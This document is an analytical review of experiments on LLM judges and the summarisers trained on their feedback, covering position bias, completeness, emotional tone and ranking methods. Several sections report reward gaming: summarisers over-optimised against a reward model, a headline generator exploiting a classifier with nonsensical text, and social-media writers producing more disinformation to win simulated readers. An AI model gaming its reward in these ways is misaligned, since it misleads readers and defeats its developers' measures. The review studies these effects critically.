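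Wan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o tends to lose track of the middle when it acts as a judge. On average, it was less accurate with the relevant documents in the middle than at the beginning, but only by 1.6 percentage points. On two small datasets, with 40 summaries of medical papers and 90 from MultiNews, it was more accurate with the relevant documents in the middle than in their original order. The results are stronger evidence that order affects the judge than of which position is worst.

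The judge was also used to detect unsupported statements, not omissions. Newer judges may handle long sources better, since those tested by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues gave the human summaries a larger lead on informativeness when the research papers were longer. The explanation is also weak for short news reports, which a judge can probably process in full.

Researchers could test whether a judge neglects particular positions by moving the inspectors' warning to different places in a long article and asking the judge to compare the same two summaries each time. If its preference for Y over X stayed constant, such neglect would not explain the bias. Repeating the warning within the article would show whether frequency has a separate effect.

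### Preferences learned from people

Developers often train LLMs on human preferences, so if people favour summaries that focus on the main story, LLM judges may have learned to favour them too. Hu and colleagues examined what people valued in summaries, using comparisons and ratings that OpenAI collected for Stiennon and colleagues' study.

The analysis covered 5,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, plus 2,058 Reddit pairs and 1,254 news pairs formed from summaries that labellers had rated separately. GPT-4 checked features such as fluency, unsupported facts and relevance to the main subject, while simple calculations measured length and the amount of source text each summary reused.

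Hu and colleagues then applied the Bradley-Terry model to the features. When people preferred one summary to another, they counted every feature found only in the preferred summary as beating every feature found only in the rejected one. The model gives each feature a strength, and a feature's estimated chance of beating another is its share of the two features' combined strength.

| Feature of the summary | Strength, Reddit comparisons | Strength, news pairs |
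|---|---|---|
| Same purpose as the source | 0.0742 | 0.0750 |
| High reuse of source text | 0.0395 | 0.0750 |
| Minimal reuse of source text | 0.0130 | 0.0067 |
| Longest quarter, by characters | 0.0335 | 0.0875 |
| Shortest quarter, by characters | 0.0139 | 0.0053 |
| No facts outside the main focus | 0.0378 | 0.0317 |
| Many facts outside the main focus | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |

The results for news count against a simple version of this explanation. People favoured long summaries that used more of the source over short ones. Under the model, the longest quarter of summaries had a 94% chance of beating the shortest quarter, compared with 71% for Reddit. A judge that had learned these preferences would be more likely to rank Y, the longest and most complete summary of the fire, above X.

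But people also disliked facts outside the source's main focus, and this preference could work against completeness. GPT-4 decided whether a fact was related to the core subject. It might have classed the inspectors' warning as off-focus in a story about a fire, even though the warning is a key fact. A judge that had learned to avoid off-focus facts could prefer X to Y. Hu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how strong this dislike is for news. In their estimates, having many off-focus facts is the least favoured feature, but their discussion calls the impact of such facts minimal.

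The estimates don't isolate the effect of each feature. Long summaries usually reuse more of the source, so a preference for length can look like a preference for coverage, or the reverse. The reuse score counts matching text whether or not it is important, so it doesn't measure completeness. GPT-4 also made mistakes when labelling the features, and in a manual check of 50 summaries it was right about relevance to the main focus 83% of the time. None of the features captures sensational wording, so the study can't show whether people reward it.

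The link from these human choices to LLM judges is also indirect. GPT-4 (March 2023 version) agreed with the labellers on 73% of the Reddit comparisons, and on 81% of those where the labellers were most confident. It could have learned their preferences during training, or it could have recognised the better summaries independently. Researchers could test this by comparing the same model before and after preference training, after giving both versions enough practice in judging to follow the task. If the earlier version already favoured prominent content to the same extent, preference training could not be the source of the bias.

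## Training experiments that measured completeness

A judge's bias affects a summariser only if the summariser learns it. Several teams have trained summarisers on LLM feedback and then measured how much important content the summaries kept. Completeness rose in most of these experiments, though often only slightly, and the size of the gain depended on whether the judge ranked or scored whole summaries or checked them fact by fact.

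### Training on direct rankings

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, introduced GPTRank, in which an LLM judge reads an article with several candidate summaries, explains how they compare and then ranks them. The researchers first trained BART, which has about 350 million parameters, to imitate about 10,000 GPT-3.5 summaries of news articles from CNN/DailyMail. For between 100 and 1,000 further articles, versions of this model then wrote eight candidates each, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 (both March 2023 versions) ranked them. The researchers used these rankings to train the model further with BRIO's contrastive loss.

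For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of BART to imitate GPT-4's summaries, at a similar cost in LLM calls. They then compared the two models' summaries of 50 articles by hand. On salience, the model trained on GPT-4's rankings won 28 comparisons, lost 9 and tied 13 (reported as 41 wins to 22, with ties counted as wins for both). The summaries were almost the same length on average, so the model trained on rankings didn't win by writing more.

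If direct rankings had taught the summariser to drop important facts, it should have lost on salience. But nobody counted the key facts in each summary, and a summary can focus on the most important ones while omitting several others. The evaluators also agreed on only 55% of comparisons.

A larger summariser, the three-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, did well in GPT-4's evaluation after training on GPT-4's rankings, but it wrote much longer summaries than the other systems. Liu, Shi and colleagues warn that this makes the result hard to interpret, because people and LLMs both tend to rate longer summaries more highly. The rankings may have favoured longer summaries and so trained the model to write them, although a longer summary also has room for more facts.

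The judges were inconsistent. Given two summaries, GPT-4 chose the second 74% of the time, excluding ties, and changed its verdict in 51% of cases when the order was reversed. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 66% and 45%. GPT-4's verdicts still partly reflected the summaries' content. Its agreement with the majority of the expert evaluators was 0.191 on salience, about the same as a single crowd worker's 0.189, but only 0.051 on coherence.

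### Ranking by content units

SCURank, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, ranks summaries using a calculation based on facts instead of a judge's verdict. It uses GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, only to split each candidate summary into content units. From summary Y of the factory fire, the model might extract "A gas leak caused a factory fire", "The fire killed three people" and "Inspectors had warned the owner in March".

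A smaller model then turns every unit from every candidate into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups units with similar vectors, and each unit scores the size of its cluster. If five candidates each state the death toll once, that fact is worth five points to each of them. The score of a summary $s$ is

$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|s|}} \sum_{u \in s} |C(u)|,$$

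where $u$ is a content unit, $|C(u)|$ is the number of units in its cluster and $|s|$ is the length of the summary in tokens.

Dividing the score by the square root of the summary's length offsets the advantage of long summaries, which have room for more units. On CNN/DailyMail, it reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.13. Dividing by the full length overcorrected, giving a correlation of −0.14.

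To test the method, Wang and colleagues had nine LLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. They also used an existing set of candidate summaries of the same CNN/DailyMail articles, all written by a single LLM. They trained BART with the contrastive loss on rankings from GPTRank or SCURank, both of which used GPT-4o mini. They trained another version to imitate all the candidates without ranking them.

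The researchers tested the models on 54 CNN/DailyMail and 53 XSum articles with new human-written reference summaries. The table shows ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five training runs for CNN/DailyMail and ten for XSum.

| Training candidates | Measure | No ranking | GPTRank | SCURank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
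| CNN/DailyMail, one LLM | ROUGE-1 | 42.3 ± 0.11 | 43.0 ± 0.35 | 44.3 ± 0.87 |
| CNN/DailyMail, one LLM | BERTScore | 68.6 ± 0.08 | 69.1 ± 0.38 | 69.9 ± 0.50 |
| CNN/DailyMail, nine LLMs | ROUGE-1 | 43.8 ± 0.83 | 43.8 ± 1.12 | 44.8 ± 0.28 |
| CNN/DailyMail, nine LLMs | BERTScore | 69.9 ± 0.27 | 69.7 ± 0.66 | 70.0 ± 0.27 |
| XSum, nine LLMs | ROUGE-1 | 45.3 ± 0.11 | 44.2 ± 1.67 | 45.4 ± 0.26 |
| XSum, nine LLMs | BERTScore | 70.6 ± 0.09 | 70.3 ± 0.58 | 70.8 ± 0.25 |

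SCURank scored higher than GPTRank in every row, but the gaps are small, and several are smaller than the spread across GPTRank's own runs. On CNN/DailyMail with nine LLMs, only one of Wang and colleagues' six automatic measures showed a significant difference (p = 0.043), while all six did on XSum. With nine LLMs, SCURank also barely improved on training without a ranking. The six measures are based on similarity to a reference summary, so they reflect completeness only indirectly.

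In the human evaluation, three crowd workers rated the completeness of the GPTRank and SCURank models' summaries from 1 to 5, using 30 articles from each dataset. They rated the SCURank model's summaries as more complete on both datasets, with p-values below 0.01. If the test treated the three ratings of each summary as independent, those p-values are too low.

Overall preference was less decisive on XSum, where the SCURank model won 40% of comparisons, lost 20% and tied the rest. With 30 articles, that is 12 wins and 6 losses. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time.

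The crowd workers did not rate summaries from the model trained without rankings, so their ratings can't show whether GPTRank made summaries less complete or SCURank made them more complete. The 2023 experiment did include a model trained without rankings, and that model did worse on salience than the one trained on GPTRank's rankings.

### The example of sensational content

Wang and colleagues suggest that an LLM's preference between summaries "can be biased towards sensational content". They base this on two summaries of one article about a British party leader who distanced herself from her partner's blog. The GPTRank model's summary repeats some of the partner's remarks about rape and paedophilia. The SCURank model's summary describes the posts in general terms and adds that the couple met after she asked him to correct something he had written about her.

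This is weak evidence for the suggestion. The remarks are shocking, but they are facts and the reason the newspaper ran the story, so including them is different from calling a fire a "nightmare". How the couple met is a minor detail by comparison, and a reader might reasonably find the GPTRank summary more informative. Both summaries mention the subject of the posts, so the SCURank model did not avoid the sensational part of the story.

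In this example, Wang and colleagues credit SCURank with keeping a distinctive detail, but its scores favour facts that many candidate summaries share. SCURank also ranked only the training summaries. The BART model then wrote the test summary on its own, so the ranking method may have had little to do with which detail that summary included.

Three LLM judges from 2025, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also compared the two models' summaries in both orders and preferred the SCURank model's on both datasets. If the GPTRank model's summaries really were more sensational, judges with a strong bias toward sensational content should have preferred them. But the judges were asked which summary was richer in information and focused on the most important points, and they might have chosen differently if asked only which was better.

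### Unstable rankings

GPTRank may have produced less complete summaries without favouring particular kinds of content. Wang and colleagues ranked the candidate summaries for 1,000 articles five times with each method and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the runs agreed. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, here multiplied by 100.

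| Method | Kendall's τ | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPTRank, candidates in a fixed order | 76.8 | 88% |
| GPTRank, candidates shuffled | 16.7 | 58% |
| SCURank | 66.1 | 83% |

The last column assumes no ties. All three values of τ are somewhat inflated, because for each article Wang and colleagues used the run that agreed best with the others. SCURank ignores the order of the candidates, but its results can still vary because GPT-4o mini may split the summaries differently each time.

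When two GPTRank runs agree on only 58% of pairs, many of the training labels are close to arbitrary. The contrastive loss then trains the summariser to rank one candidate above another for no consistent reason. A judge whose only criterion was completeness could still train a poor summariser if its rankings were this noisy.

The automatic scores are consistent with this explanation. With candidates from nine LLMs, the GPTRank model did no better than the model trained without a ranking, as expected if it had learned little from the rankings. Its ROUGE-1 scores also varied more between runs than the SCURank model's (1.12 against 0.28 on CNN/DailyMail, and 1.67 against 0.26 on XSum). With candidates from a single LLM, however, the SCURank model's scores varied more.

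GPTRank's high agreement with itself when the candidates stayed in the same order doesn't mean that its rankings were sound, since a judge that always put the second candidate first would also agree with itself perfectly. If the prompt listed the nine LLMs' summaries in the same order for every article, position bias would consistently favour certain LLMs. BART would then learn to select content and write as those LLMs do, which could make its summaries more or less complete.

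Researchers could separate the effect of noise from that of a preference for prominent content by averaging GPTRank's rankings over many random orders before training. If the trained model's summaries were still less complete than those from SCURank training, noise would be a less likely cause. Researchers could also add noise to SCURank's rankings until two runs agreed on only 58% of pairs. If SCURank's advantage in completeness then disappeared, its stability would probably explain most of that advantage.

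### SCURank also rewards frequent facts

SCURank's preference for widely shared facts can put a less complete summary first. Suppose five candidates describe the factory fire. All five give the death toll, four mention the gas leak, and only Y mentions the inspectors' warning. Suppose also that X and Y are longer versions of the summaries in the original example, with 36 and 49 tokens. Their scores are

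$$\Phi(X) = \frac{5+4}{\sqrt{36}} = \frac{9}{6} = 1.50, \qquad \Phi(Y) = \frac{5+4+1}{\sqrt{49}} = \frac{10}{7} \approx 1.43.$$

X ranks above Y, although Y states every fact in X and adds a warning. The warning is worth only one point because no other candidate mentions it, and that point doesn't make up for Y's 13 extra tokens.

Wang and colleagues require at least two units for a cluster, so HDBSCAN classes the warning as noise. SCURank treats each noise unit as its own cluster, so the warning scores 1. If Wang and colleagues had discarded it instead, Y would score 9/7, or about 1.29.

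More generally, suppose a summary of $L$ tokens has unit scores that add up to $T$. Adding a fact that scores $k$ and takes $t$ tokens raises the final score only if

$$k > T\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{t}{L}} - 1\right).$$

For X, with $T = 9$, $L = 36$ and $t = 13$, the fact must score more than 1.5. Including the warning would raise the summary's score if just one other candidate mentioned it, or if Y could state it in eight extra tokens instead of 13.

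With more candidates, a rare fact can need a higher score, because the scores of common facts grow. Suppose there are nine candidates, as in the experiments with nine LLMs, and all nine mention the deaths while seven mention the leak. The total for X rises to 16, and the warning must now score more than 2.67, so at least three candidates have to mention it. Wang and colleagues expect SCURank to be more competitive with more candidates, but adding them could put a fact that only one summary includes at a greater disadvantage.

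The formula may reward repetition, because as published it does not limit a fact to one count per summary. In the example with five candidates, suppose X gave the death toll twice and grew to 49 tokens. The death-toll cluster would then contain six units, two of them from X. X would score $(6+6+4)/7$, or about 2.29, and Y would score $(6+4+1)/7$, or about 1.57. However, the extractor might merge the two statements, and LLMs seldom repeat themselves so plainly.

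SCURank has this preference, yet it produced the model that people rated as more complete. Facts that many LLMs include are often important, so favouring them can help a summariser cover the main points. SCURank also adds up the scores of all the facts, so a summary with several common facts ranks above one with few. The method is likely to do harm when an important fact is rare, as in the factory fire. The average completeness ratings don't show how the models handled such facts.

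### Overall scores and fact-by-fact scores

Song and colleagues compared feedback on whole summaries with feedback that checks individual facts. They used DPO to train four copies of Llama 3 8B on their dataset, FeedSum, each with a different form of LLM feedback. For one copy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 2024 gave each summary a single overall score from 1 to 5. For another, the 70-billion-parameter version did the same. For the other two, the larger model scored faithfulness, completeness and conciseness separately, from 1 to 5 for one copy and as percentages based on individual sentences and key facts for the other. Song and colleagues averaged these three scores to form the preference pairs.

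Human annotators then checked each model's summaries of 70 documents. They measured completeness against key facts selected by people, and conciseness as the share of a summary's sentences that matched a key fact.

| Feedback used to train Llama 3 8B | Completeness | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.902 | 0.784 |
| 8B judge, overall score | 0.669 | 0.868 | 0.826 |
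| 70B judge, overall score | 0.675 | 0.947 | 0.840 |
| 70B judge, three scores from 1 to 5 | 0.664 | 0.925 | 0.869 |
| 70B judge, sentences and key facts | 0.697 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

The overall scores are the closest to direct ranking, because the judge formed one impression of the whole summary. Training on them raised completeness by 0.033 or 0.039. Completeness rose even with the weaker judge, although faithfulness fell. If these judges favoured prominent facts, the preference was too weak to make the average summary less complete.

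Fact-by-fact feedback raised completeness by 0.061. This supports the idea that a judge gives better feedback when it has specific facts to look for. However, with only 70 documents, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between forms of feedback may be due to chance. Asking the judge for three separate scores from 1 to 5 did not lead to more complete summaries than asking for one.

To explain that last result, Song and colleagues suggest that the trained model may have learned to sound like an LLM more than to select the right facts. Their 13 summarisers included three older systems, such as BART. When the judges used a 1-to-5 scale, LLMs wrote 89% to 95% of the preferred summaries, and the older systems wrote 61% to 81% of the rejected ones. With fact-by-fact feedback, the older systems wrote 19% of the preferred summaries and LLMs wrote 69% of the rejected ones.

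Gains were smaller in a larger automated evaluation on 1,400 documents. Completeness rose from 0.583 to 0.594 and 0.595 with overall scores and to 0.614 with fact-by-fact feedback, but fell to 0.581 with three scores from 1 to 5. The evaluator was a large Llama 3 model using the same fact-by-fact procedure as the most successful feedback, which could favour the model trained on that feedback. But human evaluators also ranked that model first.

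The automated test would also miss some of the omissions that matter most for the claim. It takes its key facts from each dataset's reference summary, so if the reference leaves out the inspectors' warning, a model isn't penalized for omitting it too. A model that includes a sentence about the warning gets a lower conciseness score, because that sentence matches no key fact.

Song and colleagues publicly released their best-performing model as SummLlama3-8B. In the human evaluation, its summaries scored 0.697 for completeness, against 0.659 for Llama 3 70B without the same training. That training also raised the 70B model's score from 0.596 to 0.632 in the automated test.

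Completeness fell when the researchers used the same feedback in other ways. In automated tests, it fell to 0.558 when they trained a reward model and used it in reinforcement learning, and to 0.551 when they trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the summary with the highest average score for each document. They suspect that the reward model had difficulty assessing summaries accurately. Because the training method can also lower completeness, a lower score after training doesn't establish that the judge undervalued it.

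### When the labels reward something else

Song and colleagues also built preference pairs from one quality at a time. The automated results show how strongly the choice of quality affects what a summariser omits:

| Quality used to choose the pairs | Completeness | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.583 | 0.864 | 0.450 |
| Faithfulness | 0.577 | 0.942 | 0.686 |
| Completeness | 0.640 | 0.846 | 0.438 |
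| Conciseness | 0.493 | 0.877 | 0.892 |
| Average of all three | 0.614 | 0.931 | 0.659 |

Training for conciseness reduced completeness by 0.090, a larger change than any gain in this part of the study. A strong preference for brief, focused summaries is therefore enough to make a summariser leave things out, even if the judge has no bias toward sensational wording or frequent facts.

Averaging the scores can hide the trade-off between completeness and conciseness. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (Liu, Ding and Henao, 2026) points out that a summary scoring 0.9 for completeness and 0.1 for conciseness has the same total as one scoring 0.1 and 0.9. Training a summariser on totals therefore does not favour the more complete summary.

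They used FeedSum's fact-by-fact scores to train models that adjust to the user's request. When the prompt asks for a more complete summary, the ranking score becomes

$$S^* = S_{\text{com}} + S_{\text{con}} - \delta\,(S_{\text{con}} - S_{\text{com}}) = (1+\delta)\,S_{\text{com}} + (1-\delta)\,S_{\text{con}},$$

where $S_{\text{com}}$ and $S_{\text{con}}$ are the scores for completeness and conciseness, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The rearranged version on the right shows that the adjustment simply gives more weight to completeness. With $\delta = 0.5$, the two summaries above score 1.4 and 0.6 instead of tying at 1.0.

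Another term in the training loss rewards new summaries for moving in the requested direction. Liu, Ding and Henao trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral on news, how-to guides and everyday dialogues. They report overall performance comparable to leading summarisers and strong control over the balance between completeness and conciseness. The method can correct a poor balance only if the completeness score is accurate. If the score overlooks the inspectors' warning, giving the score more weight won't restore the warning to the summary.

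### A judge that scored coverage

In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) checked how well their judges measured completeness before training on the scores. Their models read political texts from the left and the right and summarised one side's position in a single sentence.

Five annotators highlighted the main arguments in 50 source articles. To test possible measures, the researchers then built 370 summaries containing different selections of those arguments, so they knew what share each summary covered. They also added false or opposing arguments to some summaries to test faithfulness separately.

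An LLM judge scored each summary's coverage from 1 to 5. With Mistral 7B, a 2024 model, as the judge, the scores had a correlation of 0.707 with true coverage, compared with 0.527 for the recall version of BERTScore. But BERTScore correctly picked the more complete of two summaries 81.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the judge. The 1-to-5 scale may put the judge at a disadvantage in this task, because two summaries can get the same score even when one covers more.

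In the training experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote nine summaries of each article, and Qwen2.5 14B, another 2024 model, scored them for coverage and faithfulness. The researchers used the scores in two ways. One method selected the best of the nine summaries. The other built preference pairs from the scores and trained Llama on them with DPO, repeating the cycle ten times. Political science students then identified which of the article's key points each summary included.

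| Method | Human coverage score | Key points included | Key points omitted | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary, no selection or training | 0.347 | 1.34 | 3.06 | 40.8 |
| Best of nine | 0.410 | 1.54 | 2.88 | 37.1 |
| DPO on the judge's preferences | 0.437 | 1.72 | 2.50 | 42.9 |

Length explains little of the improvement. After DPO, summaries included 29% more key points but were only 5% longer, and selecting the best of nine raised coverage while making summaries shorter. Faithfulness also improved, from 0.642 to 0.724 with DPO, so the model did not increase its coverage score by inventing arguments.

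This experiment is the clearest example of a tested judge being used to train a more complete summariser, and people confirmed the final result. But the judge was asked specifically about coverage, on a scale that defined each point by how many main arguments the summary included. Developers who ask only which summary is better may not get the same result. The students also sometimes disagreed about the key points. In a small check, about a third of one annotator's highlights in the source documents had no match in another's.

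Even the best model left out more than half of the key points, partly because it had only one sentence to cover them. Average coverage doesn't show whether the model learned to include rare arguments or became better at including common ones. Ri and colleagues could test the effect of frequency across sources by counting how many source documents make each argument and calculating coverage separately for common and rare arguments.

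### Training too hard on an imperfect reward

Training summarisers to score higher with a judge can improve their summaries at first and then make them worse. Stiennon and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a reward model trained on human choices between summaries. They trained several summarisers against an early version of the reward model, each with a different penalty for moving away from the starting model. Labellers then compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries.

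Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation. As the summarisers moved further from the starting model, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but the labellers' ratings fell. Eventually, labellers gave lower ratings to the summaries that the reward model scored higher, an effect called over-optimisation.

The reward model had learned most of what the labellers wanted. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the largest model tested this way scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for human evaluators. When the edit also shortened the summary, the model did so only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for humans. A summariser could exploit such a preference for length, but there is no evidence that it caused the decline.

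Training a model to write summaries can also make a measure of those summaries less accurate. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries by models trained only to imitate people. On summaries by models trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. An LLM judge that detects omissions in ordinary summaries may likewise do worse on summaries from a model trained to score well with that judge.

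Most of the experiments on completeness used milder optimisation than the experiments in which models deteriorated. Selecting the best of $N$ summaries shifts a model's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.3 for the nine summaries in the study by Ri and colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues illustrate over-optimisation with a model whose KL divergence was 250. DPO can shift the distribution much further than selection does, especially over repeated rounds.

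In FeedSum, the automated completeness score was almost the same with 13,000 fact-by-fact training pairs (0.613) as with 92,000 (0.614), so more data of the same kind did not make the summaries less complete. But Song and colleagues did not vary the strength of the penalty, so a summariser pushed harder toward the same judge's preferences could still lose facts.

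## Training experiments that measured emotional tone

If LLM judges favour sensational wording, summarisers trained on their rankings should become more sensational. Nobody appears to have tested this with an LLM judge that ranks summaries, but several teams have trained models on other preferences or rewards and compared their output before and after training. Some models became calmer and others more dramatic.

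### Summaries that became more neutral

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. They kept only sources that a classifier rated as clearly positive or negative. They first trained the models to imitate reference summaries (supervised training), then trained them on preferences, using either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

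A classifier scored the sentiment of each summary, and the researchers calculated the variance of these scores across the dataset. In the table, β is the weight of the KL penalty.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from supervised training | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 0.210 | – | 35.8 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% | 36.2 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% | 36.8 |
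| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% | 37.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% | 36.4 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% | 36.7 |

Variance fell at every setting. That alone doesn't prove the summaries became neutral, because variance would also fall if they all became equally angry. But three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and rated those from training on preferences as more neutral, with an average score of 2.1, compared with 3.4 for those from supervised training (lower is more neutral).

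The training may have removed some emotion that belonged in the summaries. Readers would lose nothing if "terrifying" and "nightmare" were removed from summary Z of the factory fire, but a summary of a distressed Reddit post should probably convey the distress. With PPO at β = 0.1, a measure of the difference in sentiment between sources and summaries rose from 0.082 to 0.145, which suggests that the training removed more than exaggeration.

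The experiment doesn't test an LLM judge, because people labelled the training data. *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, an earlier paper by the same group (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, June 2026), states that the preference pairs come from human annotations. The result is evidence against the idea that preference training always makes summaries more sensational, but an LLM judge's preferences could differ from those of the human annotators.

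The June paper also compares summaries with their sources in eight languages. In English, sentiment variance was 25% lower in the summaries than in the sources, and in Hungarian it was 38% lower. Preference training may not account for the whole difference, because shortening a text may remove emotion and the researchers used machine translation to produce the versions in other languages. Some figures also differ between the two papers. The June paper reports a variance of 0.138 for DPO, below all three values in the later paper.

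### Whether the KL penalty caused the change

Krasitskii and colleagues argue that the KL penalty suppresses emotional words because these words are relatively rare and unpredictable. They point out that variance fell as β rose.

This explanation conflicts with how the penalty works. The penalty keeps the summariser close to a reference model, which here was the model after supervised training, a common choice according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The reference model had the highest variance in the table. When preference training starts, the two models are identical and the penalty is at its minimum of zero, so it cannot start a shift toward neutral wording. Once the reward has moved the summariser, the penalty pulls it back toward the reference model.

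Suppose the supervised model writes an emotional and a neutral summary equally often, and the reward for the neutral one is higher by 0.1. The formula for the theoretical optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{emotional})}{\pi^*(\text{neutral})} = e^{-0.1/\beta}.$$

The emotional summary would then make up 12% of the output at β = 0.05, 27% at 0.1 and 38% at 0.2. In the experiment, however, a stronger penalty preserved less of the original emotion, the opposite of the expected effect.

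Other studies support the theory, although they measured the variety of a model's output rather than its sentiment. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), output became more varied as β increased. *SuperHF* (2023) reports that a model trained without a penalty wrote very similar answers, while one trained with a penalty of 0.35 kept almost all its original variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for planning tasks.

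Unfinished training could explain part of the trend for DPO, because a higher β also makes its updates larger. This doesn't explain the trend for PPO, where β multiplies only the penalty.

Krasitskii and colleagues also estimated how the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's limit on the size of updates each affected emotional words. They report that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative effect, but in their table each component's positive and negative shares add up to 100%. The 82% is therefore the share of the penalty's own effect that was negative, compared with 58% for the reward. The table doesn't show which of the two had the larger effect overall.

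The June paper compares the components and attributes 62% of the suppression to the penalty, but that doesn't establish that the penalty caused the drift. If the reward made an emotional word more likely, the penalty would push the word back toward its original probability. The analysis would count that push as suppression, even though the word might still be more common than before training.

### The modified penalty

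To preserve emotion, Krasitskii and colleagues weakened the penalty on emotional words. Each word's share of the penalty is multiplied by

$$w_i = 1 - \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{sent}}(t_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{sent}}(t_i)$ is 1 if token $t_i$ carries sentiment and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the penalty on such a token is halved.

At β = 0.1, the change raised PPO's sentiment variance from 0.121 to 0.158 with $\gamma = 0.3$ and to 0.167 with $\gamma = 0.5$. ROUGE-L fell slightly, from 36.8 to 36.5 and 36.3, respectively. The annotators' average rating rose from 2.1 to 2.9, still below the 3.4 for supervised training.

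The researchers say this reduced the drift by 18.2% and 21.7%, but their figures give a larger effect. Preference training had lowered the variance by 0.089, and the modified penalty restored 0.037 or 0.046 of that (42% or 52%). The published percentages are close to the gain divided by the full supervised variance of 0.210 (17.6% and 21.9%), so they understate how much of the lost variance returned.

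Ordinary PPO with β = 0.05 was a simpler change and worked better on this measure. Its variance was 0.184, which recovered 71% of the lost variance, and its ROUGE-L was almost the same at 36.2. The results therefore don't show that emotional words need special treatment.

The modified penalty and the lower β both raised variance, so the experiment's results agree with each other but conflict with the theory. The reward could still have started the drift. Krasitskii and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may contribute, and suggest that neutral wording is a safe choice when annotators disagree about emotional wording. Comparing the sentiment of preferred and rejected summaries in the training pairs would test this directly. If people mostly chose the calmer summary, the reward would be enough to explain why the model became calmer.

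### A reward for sensational headlines

In an older experiment, *Clickbait?* (2019), Xu, Wu and colleagues used a reward that favoured drama to produce Chinese headlines that would attract readers. They trained a small classifier to distinguish news headlines that had received many comments from headlines written by a summariser, and used its score as the reward. On 100 headlines that people had labelled as sensational or not, the classifier was right only 65% of the time.

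The headline generator, a summariser that predates LLMs, first learned to imitate headlines from the microblogging site Sina Weibo. Xu and colleagues then combined imitation with reinforcement learning. In one version, they gave both parts a fixed weight. In the other, the weight depended on $\alpha$, the classifier's score for the headline that the model was learning to imitate:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{imitation}}$$

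The model mostly copied the original headline's style when that headline was sensational, and relied more on the reward when it was plain. Ten annotators judged the headlines for 50 articles.

| Headlines | Judged sensational | Judged fluent | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42.6% | 80.0% | 34.5 |
| ROUGE as the reward | 45.2% | 80.0% | 36.3 |
| Sensationalism as the reward, fixed weight | 51.8% | 79.4% | 35.1 |
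| Sensationalism as the reward, varying weight | 60.8% | 79.4% | 34.3 |
| Written by people | 57.8% | 80.6% | – |

The reward for sensationalism raised the share of sensational headlines by 9 to 18 percentage points, while a reward for similarity to the original headline raised it by less than 3. Reinforcement learning alone therefore explains little of the change. With the varying weight, the model's headlines were about as sensational as people's.

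Some of the added drama came only from wording. For an article about a faulty Nikon camera, the original model generated a headline about the camera producing black spots in photographs. The trained model kept this fact but put "In Serious Trouble!" in front of it, much as summary Z adds drama to summary X. Other headlines changed the content, for instance by adding a large sum of money. Fluency and ROUGE-1 barely changed, so a developer who monitored only those measures could have missed the shift. The annotators did not check whether the headlines were accurate.

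Xu and colleagues also found that a model could exploit the classifier's mistakes. The classifier scored one headline about wearable devices 0.99996 out of 1, even though it ended in a string of unrelated words. Training on an imperfect reward can therefore produce nonsensical headlines as well as sensational ones, a form of the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues observed.

### Preferences of simulated readers

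The experiment closest to training on an LLM judge's preferences used social media posts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B write pairs of posts about CNN/DailyMail articles. GPT-4o Mini, a 2024 model, played 20 readers with different personalities, and each reader chose a post. El and Zou then trained the writing models to imitate the posts that most readers preferred. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the readers' comments.

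GPT-4o then checked the posts for disinformation, such as an inflated death toll. The two writing models changed in opposite directions:

| Model | Before training | Trained on preferred posts | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

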